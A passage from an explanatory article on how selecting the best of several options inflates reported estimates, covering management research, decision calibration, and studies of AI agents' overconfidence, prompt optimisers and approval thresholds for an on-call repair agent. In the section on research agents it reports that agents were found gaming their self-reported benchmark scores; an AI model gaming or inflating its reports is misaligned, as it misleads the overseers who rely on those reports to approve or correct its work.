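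Calibration is exact in the two-task example but approximate in practice, and a small average error can hide very large errors in the few cases that a selection process chooses. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found this problem throughout a branch of management research. In the studies they criticise, researchers fit a statistical model to past records, use it to find better decisions, such as which patients should get which treatment, and then estimate the improvement. The records don't contain the outcomes of the new decisions, because nobody has made them yet, so the researchers fill in those outcomes with a model's predictions.

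Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and identified 55 papers that reported an improvement of this sort. In 53 of them, the improvement came from a model's predictions, and in 35 it came from the very model that had picked the decisions. Only nine reported a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of the nine allowed for the selection. Many papers offered no defence of the method. The defences that did appear were of four types:

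- The model is accurate on data that it wasn't fitted to, gives stable results when refitted, and is well calibrated.
- The past decisions were random, so the records are a fair sample of what each decision leads to.
- The model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship.
- The researchers split their data, using one part to choose the decisions and fitting a separate model to the other part to evaluate them.

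To test these defences, Bastani and colleagues simulated a refugee assignment problem in which the true average gain from reassigning people was zero. Two earlier studies had proposed sending refugees to the cities where a model predicted they would be most likely to find work, and reported employment gains of 22 to 75 percent. The simulation has 43 locations and artificial refugees whose ages, education and countries of origin follow the published statistics. Each refugee's chance of finding work is the average of a personal component and a location component, so everyone gains equally from a better location. As long as every location is full, reassigning people can therefore change who finds work but not how many do on average.

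The researchers trained the models on 33,000 artificial refugees and used them to assign another 1,000. Using the method from one of the earlier studies produced an estimated gain of around 60 percent. The false gain was extreme for gradient-boosted trees, a powerful but unstable method, and moderate for the other two types of model, though other versions of the simulation reversed that order. Refitting the models on resampled data, as the other earlier study had done, left a large false gain for two of the three types.

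As Bastani and colleagues point out, these results are about the evaluation method and do not show that the real matching programmes fail. After they shared their criticism privately, one of the refugee-matching teams supported its claimed gains with new estimates that don't rely on predicted outcomes. Such estimates use only the refugees whom the old system happened to send where the new one would have sent them, and give more weight to the rarer assignments. They are unbiased if the old assignments were random with known probabilities. But with 43 locations few refugees qualify, and in the simulation the estimates were too noisy to be much use.

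### Why accuracy and sample splitting did not help

A much simpler example in the same paper shows what goes wrong. The benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose until just below the maximum dose, then collapses to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit peaks at 1 when the dose is 99 percent of the maximum. A researcher with unlimited data from random past doses fits a straight line through the origin. The line predicts a benefit of 0.995 at the maximum dose, higher than at any other, so the researcher chooses the maximum dose, which actually has no benefit.

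The line is an excellent model by the usual standards, with a mean squared error of about 0.003. Patients given the maximum dose do worse than it predicts, so it isn't calibrated in the sense used so far, but Bastani and colleagues count it as well calibrated in a looser sense. Its expected calibration error is only about 1 point out of 100, because nearly all the error is in the top 1 percent of doses. Those doses get only 1 percent of the weight in a test on past data, but the chosen dose is one of them.

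Splitting the data doesn't help either, because the error comes from the shape of the model. A line fitted to a separate set of patients would be the same line, and would also predict 0.995 for the maximum dose.

A more flexible model may not avoid this, because flexible models need regularisation, a restraint that keeps them from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues constructed a second example in which regularisation is enough to cause the problem. In the past, nearly all refugees went to city B. Those with a certain characteristic did better there, and would have done better by the same amount in city A, but there are too few records from A to show it. The records fit two explanations, that the characteristic helps everywhere or that it helps only in B, and the regularised model attributes half of the benefit to each.

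For people in B, the two halves add up to the right prediction, so the model is accurate on almost all past records. But the model attributes half of the disadvantage of scoring low on the characteristic to B, so it predicts that low scorers would do better in A. It assigns them to A and forecasts a gain that doesn't exist. If the characteristic has an effect of b per standard deviation, the false gain averages about 0.2b per person. A model fitted to fresh records divides the credit in the same way. All four defences hold, or very nearly hold, in this example.

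Sample splitting deserves its better reputation in other settings. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) studies problems in which data not used to make a choice can show directly how that choice performs. An investor who picks a portfolio using some of last year's returns can calculate how it would have done on the rest. In such problems, the estimate runs too high only because the same data is used both to choose and to evaluate, and splitting removes that bias. However, it leaves less data for making the choice. In the paper's example with 40 assets and 100 observations, the simple average over the data used to choose the portfolios made them look better than they were. Repeated splitting into fifths made them look worse than they were, because each trial portfolio was chosen using only 80 observations.

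The difference is whether the second set of data contains actual outcomes of the chosen option or only more data for predicting them. For a repair agent, rerunning the chosen plan on new simulated failures would correct for lucky runs, but not for a dependency the simulator omits, because the new runs would omit it too.

### Calibration for a decision

If calibration on average over past cases isn't enough, one could require the predictions to be right for the decisions that people will base on them. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call this decision calibration. Their forecaster supplies a probability for each possible outcome Y, and a decision maker chooses the action δ that minimises her expected loss ℓ according to those probabilities. Before acting, she can calculate the loss she should expect by imagining that the outcome, Ŷ, really is drawn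 from the forecast. The predictions are decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if, for every loss function in the set and every decision rule that is optimal for one of them,

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ)] = E[ℓ(Y, δ)].

The left side is the average loss she calculates, and the right side is the average loss she suffers. It follows that she is not disappointed on average, and that she couldn't do better by acting as if she had one of the other loss functions in the set.

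Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a model that classifies images of skin lesions into seven types and is right about 90 percent of the time. A hospital uses the model's probabilities to decide whether to treat. At first, the hospital's real losses were generally much greater than those it would have calculated from the predictions. Zhao and colleagues then recalibrated the model by repeatedly searching for a decision rule under which the predictions were most wrong and shifting the predictions by the average error for each action. After that, the real and calculated losses almost matched.

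The framework also shows what weaker tests are good for. Confidence calibration, a common requirement for classifiers, means that when the top-ranked answer is given a probability of 77 percent, it is right 77 percent of the time. This is calibration on chosen options, with the top-ranked answer as the choice. Zhao and colleagues prove that it is exactly what a decision maker needs if she either accepts the top answer or declines to answer for a fixed penalty, and all wrong answers are equally bad. An engineer who can only approve the proposed repair or refer it to someone else is in much the same position, unless some failures are worse than others, as when a failed restart wastes a few minutes but a failed database migration may destroy the data.

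*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) uses a condition that fits the ten plans more directly. A forecaster predicts the payoff of every available action, and the predictions must be unbiased given the action they lead to. The repair agent meets this condition if its estimates for the restart are right on average over all the incidents in which it chooses the restart, and likewise for each other type of plan. The selection gap is then zero, by the same averaging argument as before, but with a separate average for each choice instead of each list.

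Calibration on chosen plans is far easier to achieve than being correct given every list of estimates. If the agent rates ten plans in steps of 10 percentage points, there are 11¹⁰ possible lists, or about 26 billion, and hardly any will occur twice. Calibration on chosen plans requires the estimates to be right only for each of the ten possible choices at each of the 11 reported levels, which makes 110 conditions. Noarov and colleagues give an algorithm whose average error under each condition shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times the condition has occurred, even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

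Neither approach fully solves the problem. Decision calibration holds only on average, and Zhao and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee for an individual patient. It can also require a lot of computation. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient method exists in general, even for decisions between two actions, though a modest amount of data is enough.

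Repairs pose a more basic difficulty, because an engineer who approves a restart learns whether it worked but nothing about the other nine plans. A doctor who finds out what a skin lesion was, by contrast, knows what both treating it and leaving it alone would have led to. The engineer's records are enough to check whether past proposals rated 77 percent likely to succeed did so 77 percent of the time, but they are much less useful for correcting the estimates that determine the next choice. The refugee-matching researchers had the same problem.

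### Would an ideal reasoner have a selection gap?

One principled objection is that selection isn't to blame. An ideal Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over how good the plans might be, and updates it on all the evidence. Its estimate for each plan is the plan's expected chance of success given everything it knows, including the other nine estimates. Such a reasoner can pick the highest of a thousand estimates without having to adjust it afterwards (Smith and Winkler, Proposition 2). On this view, an agent with a selection gap has bad estimates and needs to reason better.

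The objection is correct about the ideal reasoner, but the guarantee holds only on average, over incidents that occur as often as the prior implies, and not for each type of incident separately. Suppose the repair agent correctly halves every estimate's distance from 60 percent, and on one night all ten plans have a true chance of success of exactly 60 percent. It will still report 66 percent on average for the winner. On nights when the plans differ more than usual, its reports will be too low. The most an engineer can expect is that these errors cancel over a long series of incidents, and they will if the prior matches the incidents she actually gets.

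*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) states that the bias vanishes if the chooser knows the distribution that the true values come from. Smith and Winkler's proof holds for any prior, even a wrong one, because it concerns only what the reasoner expects given its own prior. Suppose the agent believes that its plans' true chances have a standard deviation of 8 points when they really have one of 4. The agent still halves each estimate's distance from 60. With ten plans, it reports an average of 66.9 percent for the plans it chooses, which work 62.8 percent of the time. Its estimates for plans in general are right on average, so the excess of 4.1 points is entirely a selection gap, even though the agent follows Bayes's rule exactly. If the true chances really have a standard deviation of 12 points, the agent is underconfident instead, reporting an average of 71.1 percent for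 chosen plans that work 75.4 percent of the time.

Limited computation is a separate obstacle. By Muehlhauser's definition of true value, a reasoner with unlimited computation makes no errors for selection to act on, but the agent on call has only a few minutes. It could still correct for its errors in the Bayesian way Smith and Winkler recommend, by treating its raw estimates as evidence from an unreliable instrument. To do that, it needs an accurate model of how unreliable it is and how its errors are related. The agent in the two-task example would have to realise that there are two kinds of task, learn how its ratings behave in each, and reinterpret all ten ratings accordingly. The calculation is short once somebody has described the problem this way, but coming up with the description is hard, and a calibration chart doesn't show that it is needed.

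The objection therefore only shifts the burden of proof. An agent that reasons better will tend to have a smaller gap, and comparing plans doesn't inevitably produce a large one. But an agent's claim to have already allowed for selection depends on its model of the plans and of its own errors, and an overseer with a different prior has no reason to take that model for granted. She can test the claim only against the outcomes of the plans the agent chose.

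## What has been measured in AI systems

Two kinds of experiment are relevant to the repair agent's 77 percent. Some researchers have asked agents to estimate their chance of success on one task at a time and compared the estimates with the results, which measures baseline overconfidence. Others have let a system keep whichever version of an instruction scored highest on a test, then checked that version on new test items, which measures how much selection inflates a test score. None of the studies described here measured a selection gap in stated confidence, which would require comparing an agent's confidence in plans it chose with its confidence in plans drawn at random.

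### Confidence before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems that typically require changes to several files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run or change it.

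Before the work, the estimating agent saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch. In an adversarial version of the review, it was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows by how many percentage points the average estimate exceeded the success rate.

| When the agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
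|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | +35 | +77 | +37 |
| A quarter of the way through | +32 | +65 | +31 |
| Halfway through | +28 | +58 | +10 |
| Three quarters of the way through | +12 | +45 | −10 |
| After the work | +39 | +55 | +34 |
| After the work, hunting for bugs | +26 | +40 | +20 |
| *Share of tasks solved* | *35 percent* | *22 percent* | *27 percent* |

The 73 percent average mentioned earlier comes from GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after the work (the table's 39 reflects rounding). Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99 percent. The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Among all estimates, 62 percent of those for failed attempts were 70 percent or higher, but only 11 percent of those for successful attempts were below 30 percent.

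Estimates that are uniformly too high would still be useful if good patches got higher estimates than bad ones. A common measure of this is the chance that a randomly picked success has a higher estimate than a randomly picked failure, where 50 percent is no better than guessing. For estimates from the ordinary review after the work, that chance was 58 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, 55 percent for Claude and 51 percent for Gemini. Estimates made before the work were slightly better, at 62, 64 and 53 percent, even though the agent had less information.

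With only 100 tasks, those differences could be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent that hadn't seen a patch estimated a 45 percent chance of success because it expected the exact name of a browser setting to be hard to find without outside documentation. The agent that reviewed the finished patch thought the logic looked sound and put the chance at 82 percent, but the patch failed.

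Confidence fell during the work on 71 percent of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks and 97 percent of Claude's, but these drops were nearly useless as a warning of failure. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the size of the drop had no significant relation to the outcome. Claude's confidence fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points on average) than on tasks that failed (38 points). Claude's estimates were 10 points too low three-quarters of the way through the work and 34 points too high once there was a patch to look at.

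Prompting the models to hunt for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three. When most patches fail, however, lowering every estimate equally improves calibration without helping anyone tell good patches from bad. This happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failed ones. A standard statistical rescaling of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates gave far better calibration than the bug hunt. The bug hunt may have added information for the other two models. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16, though neither difference was statistically significant.

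Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether the models were overconfident because they favored their own work. On average across 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches a 74 percent chance of success and Gemini's patches 51 percent. But Gemini gave its own patches 72 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex's patches 91 percent. The estimates were too high in every combination, so favoritism can't be the main cause.

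All of these figures measure baseline overconfidence, not the selection gap, because nobody used the estimates to choose among patches. A model may have privately tried several fixes and kept the most promising one, but there is no way to tell from the study how much this contributed.

One calculation in the paper hints at how selection could raise stated confidence. Kaddour and colleagues combined the estimates made before and after the work, taking either the average of the two or the higher one. The average exceeded the success rate by 37 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and 36 for Claude, while the higher estimate exceeded it by 44 and 46. Both estimates concern the same attempt, so taking the higher one can't improve the outcome, and the extra 7 and 10 points are all error. The models' estimates are evidently noisy enough that taking the higher of just two makes a difference. But an agent that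 chose the highest-rated of several different plans would also get a somewhat better plan.

### How models act on their own estimates

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked a wider range of models, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. The more capable Claude models overestimated theirs less, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

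In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in sequence and could accept or decline each one. Each job was a Python task that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every job would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn 50 cents per offer. The models learned the result of each job they accepted, but even after failing about half of the time, they all still predicted success rates above 50 percent. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only a little, but cut its acceptances to about half of the offers and made a profit.

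Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the decisions made sense given the estimates. A rational agent accepts a job when its estimated chance of success is above some threshold t, which may depend on how much money it has. At the threshold, it doesn't care whether it takes the job. If u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars, then

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Rearranging this shows that the next dollar is worth (1 − t)/t times as much to the agent as the last one. At a threshold of 70 percent, the next dollar is worth 43 percent as much, so the agent is risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues estimated a threshold for each model at each level of wealth. Nearly all the decisions were consistent with these thresholds, and every model was risk-averse. They concluded that the models decided approximately rationally and that their poor results came from estimates that were too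 high.

The evidence that the models decided rationally is a little weaker than it seems. Barkan and colleagues also checked that each model preferred more money to less, but their formula guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1. The models had to write their estimate immediately before their decision, so they may have just kept the decision consistent with it. Whether the decisions were rational or only consistent with the estimates, a model that overestimates its chances will accept jobs it should decline.

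Their last experiment used 499 longer programming tasks and asked the working model for a new estimate after every command. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident during the tasks because their confidence gradually rose even when they were going to fail. Kaddour and colleagues instead found that estimates from Claude Opus 4.5 fell during the work. They tested a different model and also used a different method, in which a second agent read the record of the work and considered whether it showed signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls during a task may depend on which agent gives the estimate and what the prompt tells it to look for.

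### A result from October 2026

None of these studies measured the stated confidence of a proprietary model released since the middle of 2026. The most recent evidence concerns GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with publicly available weights. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested it and two much smaller models on two sets of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. Each model estimated its chance of success five times from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged the estimates.

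| Model | Excess on the easier tasks | Excess on the harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

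Some of GLM-5.2's apparent improvement over the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested may reflect easier tasks or a more capable model rather than better self-assessment. GLM-5.2 solved about 73 percent of the easier tasks, so it couldn't have overestimated its success rate there by more than about 27 points. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22 percent of its tasks, so it could have overestimated by up to 78 points.

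### What selection does to a test score

The effect of selection is easier to see in test scores. If researchers fix an instruction in advance, its score on randomly drawn test items matches its true performance on average, so there is no baseline overconfidence to separate out. If they instead choose the instruction with the highest score, any systematic excess in that score must come from how they found it.

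In Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops, a Qwen model answers questions under a written instruction, which starts as a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the loop shows the model four of its mistakes, and the model writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores each version on a fixed set of test items and adopts the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 items that the loop never used.

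For the main study, the researchers wrote down five hypotheses before starting 336 runs. They took the mistakes shown to the model from a separate pool of questions, so a larger test set made the measurement more accurate without giving the model extra hints. The tasks were to sort questions into 50 types (TREC), sort bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solve school maths problems (GSM8K). The table gives the final test score minus the accuracy on unseen items, and the real gain over the starting instruction, both in percentage points and averaged over eight runs.

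| Task and size of model | Excess, 16 test items | Excess, 64 items | Excess, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 test items, scores exceeded accuracy on unseen items by 13 to 20 points, and with 256 items the excess shrank to between 1 and 5 points. In one group of runs, which served as an accidental control, the loop adopted a new version only if it passed a strict significance test. With 16 items, no new version passed on Banking77 or GSM8K, so the loops ended with the sentence they had started from. Their scores exceeded their accuracy on unseen items by 0.0 and 1.7 points (standard errors 4.8 and 3.5),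 compared with 13.2 and 19.6 points on the same test items for loops that adopted the highest scorer.

The hypothesis that larger test sets would shrink the excess held up best. Going from 16 items to 256 reduced it by about 15 points in three settings, and by 10.5 points on Banking77, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The other four hypotheses did worse:

- Larger test sets should lead to better instructions. They did on TREC but not on GSM8K, where no method gained more than 3.1 points.
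- Loops with 16 items should make the Banking77 instruction worse, as they had in earlier trial runs. They ended 0.6 points below the starting instruction, which is within the margin of error, although their test scores had risen by 12.5 points.
- An acceptance rule that estimates each version's true effect with the help of pilot runs should beat simply adopting the highest scorer. It ended 2.1 points behind.
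- A rule that picks the winner on half of the test items and confirms it on the other half should also do better. It ended 1.6 points behind.

Neither of the last two differences was statistically significant overall, but both rules were clearly worse in one setting. Hu and Tang suggest that the simple loop may be stricter than it looks, because once it adopts an instruction with a lucky score, later versions must beat that inflated score on the same items. Some of their figures fit this explanation, which they call lock-in. With 16 items, instructions adopted in the first round overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 predicted by the formula for the selection gap. Instructions that later replaced an adopted one overstated their gains by only 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7. However, Hu and Tang did not isolate the mechanism, and even in the first round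 the prediction was off by several points in some settings.

### Two widely used optimisers

Because their own loops are simple, Hu and Tang repeated the measurement on two existing tools for improving instructions. GEPA revises an instruction in response to its failures, reuses one validation set throughout, and returns the version that scores best on it. MIPROv2 writes a set of instructions first, then searches for the best one. Both tools used newer Qwen models, and the figures below are for validation sets of 16 items.

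| Tool and task | Gain according to the validation score | Real gain on unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA restarted from its own best result, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA restarted from its own best result, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.3 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 |

The restarted runs are the most worrying. An already good instruction is hard to improve, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck. Someone who looked only at the validation score would have seen a 25-point improvement on both tasks.

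GEPA's scores were misleading with 16 validation items and much more accurate with 256, but the larger set did not produce better instructions. Each evaluation used more of the fixed budget, so GEPA created only 9 candidates instead of 91. MIPROv2 did benefit from more items on TREC, where its real gain rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these findings don't undermine them. Hu and Tang worked only with instructions and tasks that a program can mark, not with agents that write code or repair services. Above all, every number here is a test score, and no model stated how confident it was. The results apply fairly directly to a repair agent that gets its 77 percent by trying each plan in a few simulations, but much less to an agent that simply writes down a number.

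### Research agents and benchmark scores

AI agents that do machine-learning research also search for the highest score. MLE-bench tests them on data-science competitions in which they can win medals. An agent trains many models, compares them on validation data and submits one, which the benchmark then scores on hidden test data. Toledo and colleagues (2025), cited in *AIRA_2* (2026), found that medal rates would be 9 to 13 points higher if agents could pick their final submission by test score.

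This result shows that noisy scores led the agents to pass over good submissions. It corresponds to the difference between the best plan and the chosen plan, which accounted for 3.6 of the 8.7 points in the ten-plan illustration, and doesn't measure how far the winning scores were inflated. It overstates that difference, because picking a submission by its test score favors submissions that were lucky on the test data.

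*AIRA_2* attributes the mismatch between validation and test scores partly to agents gaming their self-reported scores, and partly to using the same validation data to guide the search and to pick the winner. Bugs that inflate validation scores also contribute. Such a bug might matter little in a single randomly chosen model, but a search for the highest score will tend to select models that have it.

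*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the gap between validation and true performance stays small in ordinary research, even though a research agent could in principle tune its models to the quirks of its validation data. The amount of data may be part of the reason. If a system answers 70 percent of questions correctly, its measured score has a standard error of 11 points with 16 items, 3 points with 256 and half a point with 10,000. Selecting the best of many candidates does little harm when the measurements are that precise. A repair agent that can run only a few simulations per plan is closer to the 16-item case.

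Selection also affects the benchmark scores that developers use to compare AI systems. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider developers who try many prompts on a benchmark and report the score of the best one. They argue that the developers should report how well the whole procedure works on new tasks, which they define as

θ(B) = E[μ(W, a(B, D))].

Here D is the set of benchmark items used for tuning, a(B, D) is the prompt that tuning with budget B returns, W is a new task and μ is the expected score on it. The winning prompt's score on D matches μ only if no search took place, because a search picks whichever prompt happened to look best on those items.

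Zhang and colleagues propose a method, SIREN, that takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and a separate pool of items. It repeatedly splits the pool, using one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to score the weighted result. In experiments with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test, they found that the winning prompt's own score could be too high. In some cases, the correction changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

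SIREN's estimate is close to the average quality of the shortlist, because the weighting used in the main experiments favors better prompts only slightly. If two prompts score 70 and 60 percent, they get 52.5 and 47.5 percent of the weight. Some of the gap between the winner's score and the estimate may therefore reflect real merit rather than luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their weighted rule may not perform like the prompt the tuner would actually return.

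### An experiment that would separate the two effects

A fairly simple experiment could measure the selection gap in stated confidence. For each of many tasks, an agent drafts several plans and rates them all. The researchers then carry out the top-rated plan and a plan drawn at random from the same list, each in a fresh copy of the environment. The baseline overconfidence is the average rating of the random plans minus their average outcome. The same difference for the top-rated plans also includes the selection gap, so subtracting the baseline from it gives the selection gap.

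Suppose the agent in the earlier example, with ten plans whose true chances of success average 60 percent, also overrates every plan by 10 points.

| Plan carried out | Average rating | Success rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 70.0 percent | 60.0 percent | 10.0 points |
| Top-rated | 87.4 percent | 68.7 percent | 18.7 points |
| *Difference* | *17.4 points* | *8.7 points* | *8.7 points* |

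The selection gap is still 8.7 points. Researchers who looked only at the top-rated plans would find an excess of 18.7 points and might attribute all of it to the model's overconfidence.

The random draw must include the top-rated plan. The other nine plans lost partly because chance lowered their ratings, so drawing only from them would make baseline overconfidence look about 1 point too small and the selection gap about 1 point too large. The researchers should also use the ratings the agent gave before it chose. To test whether confidence rises after the agent commits to a plan, they can ask it for a second rating then and compare the two.

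The experiment needs many tasks because each outcome is only a success or a failure. In the illustration, if the two plans succeed or fail independently, 100 tasks would give a standard error of 6 to 7 points, which is almost as large as the gap. Researchers would need 400 to 500 tasks for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. They would need fewer if they carried out every plan on the list, or if plans for the same task tended to succeed or fail together. Repeating the analysis with lists of different lengths would also help separate the selection gap from baseline overconfidence, since only the selection gap should grow with the number of plans.

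Suvarna and colleagues came close to running this experiment. They collected 32 attempts at each task by Qwen3.5-9B and had each of their three models read the logs and score every attempt between 0 and 1. On the easier tasks, a random attempt succeeded 42.0 percent of the time, while the attempt that GLM-5.2 scored highest succeeded 64.6 percent of the time. They report how often the top-scored attempts succeeded but not their average scores, so readers can't calculate the selection gap from the paper. Suvarna and colleagues could calculate it without new runs, because every attempt already has a score and an outcome. The result would apply to a model judging finished attempts rather than rating plans in advance.

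One of their examples also shows how baseline overconfidence can hide a selection gap. Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 of 32 attempts at a task as successes when only 1 had succeeded. When nearly every option already has a rating close to the maximum, the highest rating can't be much higher than the rest. The same would be true of Gemini 3 Pro, whose estimates before the work averaged 99 percent. An experiment on such a model might therefore find almost no selection gap, and that result wouldn't carry over to a better-calibrated model that spreads its ratings more widely.

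## How selected reports mislead approval and escalation

An inflated report does the engineer no harm if she only wants the best of the agent's ten plans. Halving each estimate's distance from 60 percent corrects the estimates in this example without changing their order, so the agent would propose the same plan with or without the correction.

The number starts to matter when the engineer compares it with something outside the agent's list. She might leave the service alone until morning, ask a colleague, or apply a company rule that requires 75 percent. Suppose her colleague has a repair that works 72 percent of the time. The agent's 77 percent looks better, but plans reported at 77 percent succeed only 68.5 percent of the time, so she turns down the better repair. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, similarly distinguishes ranking treatments to find the best one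 from accurately estimating the winner's effect, which people also need "to justify deployment and set expectations".

### When the ranking changes too

The ranking is reliable only if the agent judges all its plans equally well. Suppose, for illustration, that its errors have a standard deviation of 4 points for routine restarts and 16 points for unusual fixes, while the true chances of both kinds still average 60 percent with a standard deviation of 8. On average, 64 / (64 + 16), or 80 percent, of a restart rating's distance from 60 reflects a real difference in the chance of success. For an unusual fix, the fraction is 64 / (64 + 256), or 20 percent. A restart rated at 72 percent therefore succeeds 69.6 percent of the time, and an unusual fix rated at 80 percent succeeds 64 percent of the time. The agent proposes the unusual fix because its rating is higher, so the engineer gets the worse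 plan as well as an inflated number.

An agent that doesn't know which of its estimates are noisy has a further problem, because a very high rating is itself a sign of noise. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) makes this point about people and firms, arguing that those with the most extreme results may not have the highest expected ability. If the two kinds of plan are equally common and the agent can't tell them apart, the illustration gives these figures.

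| Rating | Chance that the rating is a noisy one | Average true chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 44 percent | 65.3 percent |
| 80 percent | 77 percent | 66.8 percent |
| 90 percent | 97 percent | 66.5 percent |

A plan rated at 90 percent is slightly worse on average than one rated at 80, because almost all ratings of 90 are noisy.

### The approval rule

Whether the engineer should approve a plan depends on what she gains if it works and loses if it fails, compared with doing nothing. If p is the true chance of success, approval is worth p × gain − (1 − p) × loss on average. This is at least zero when

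p ≥ loss / (gain + loss).

Suppose a successful repair gains 1 unit and a failed one loses 3, perhaps because it prolongs the outage. The repair is then worth approving only if its chance of success is above 75 percent.

Suppose the agent from the ten-plan example reports 80 percent. At face value, approval has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. But plans reported at 80 percent succeed only 70 percent of the time on average, so the expected value is actually 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. The engineer has followed the rule correctly, but she would have done better to leave the service alone. To get an average success rate of 75 percent, she should require a raw report of 90 percent, because the average success rate is halfway between the report and 60 percent.

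If she applies the 75 percent bar to raw reports, she in effect sets the bar at a true chance of 67.5 percent. That would be right if a failure lost about twice what a success gains, so she is treating failures as a third less harmful than she believes they are. Over 100 incidents with ten plans each, she approves about 62 proposals. Their reported chances of success average 81.4 percent, but only 70.7 percent of the proposals work. She expects a total gain of 15.8 units and instead loses 10.7.

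With the bar at 90, she approves only about 4 proposals in 100 incidents and gains 0.3 units. The gain is small because of the plans, not the correction. Even the truly best of ten plans works only 72.3 percent of the time on average, which is too low when a failure loses three times what a success gains. She should reject the agent's proposal most of the time, but the inflated reports hide this.

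The 90 percent threshold applies only to this agent. If the agent also overrated every plan by 10 points, as in the proposed experiment, the threshold would have to be 100 percent. If it already corrected its estimates, a report of 80 percent would mean 80 percent, and an engineer who still required 90 percent would reject every worthwhile plan. She therefore needs to know whether the agent has corrected its estimates before she sets a threshold.

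When some ratings are noisier than others, no single approval threshold works. In the illustration, a restart needs a raw rating of about 79 percent to have a true average of 75 percent. An unusual fix would need a rating of 135 percent, which is impossible, so no rating could justify approving one. If the agent can't tell the two kinds apart, no rating justifies approving either. Raising the threshold may not improve the plans that pass. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) describe a simple model in which the average skill of those who survive selection first rises and then falls as selection continues.

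The right bar for approval can also depend on how many plans the agent compared. In the earlier example with familiar and unfamiliar faults, plans reported at 90 percent succeeded 90 percent of the time when the agent drafted one plan and 74 percent of the time when it drafted ten. At the same stakes, approving a report of 90 is worth +0.6 in the first case and −0.05 in the second, but the engineer sees the same report in both. The number of plans doesn't affect the bar in the ten-plan example, where a report of 80 means 70 whether the agent drafted one plan or a hundred.

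### Why a bar selects overestimates even with one plan

Even if the agent drafts only one plan per incident, an engineer who ignores every estimate below a threshold is still selecting among estimates. The ones that remain are too high on average, because she has discarded only low ones.

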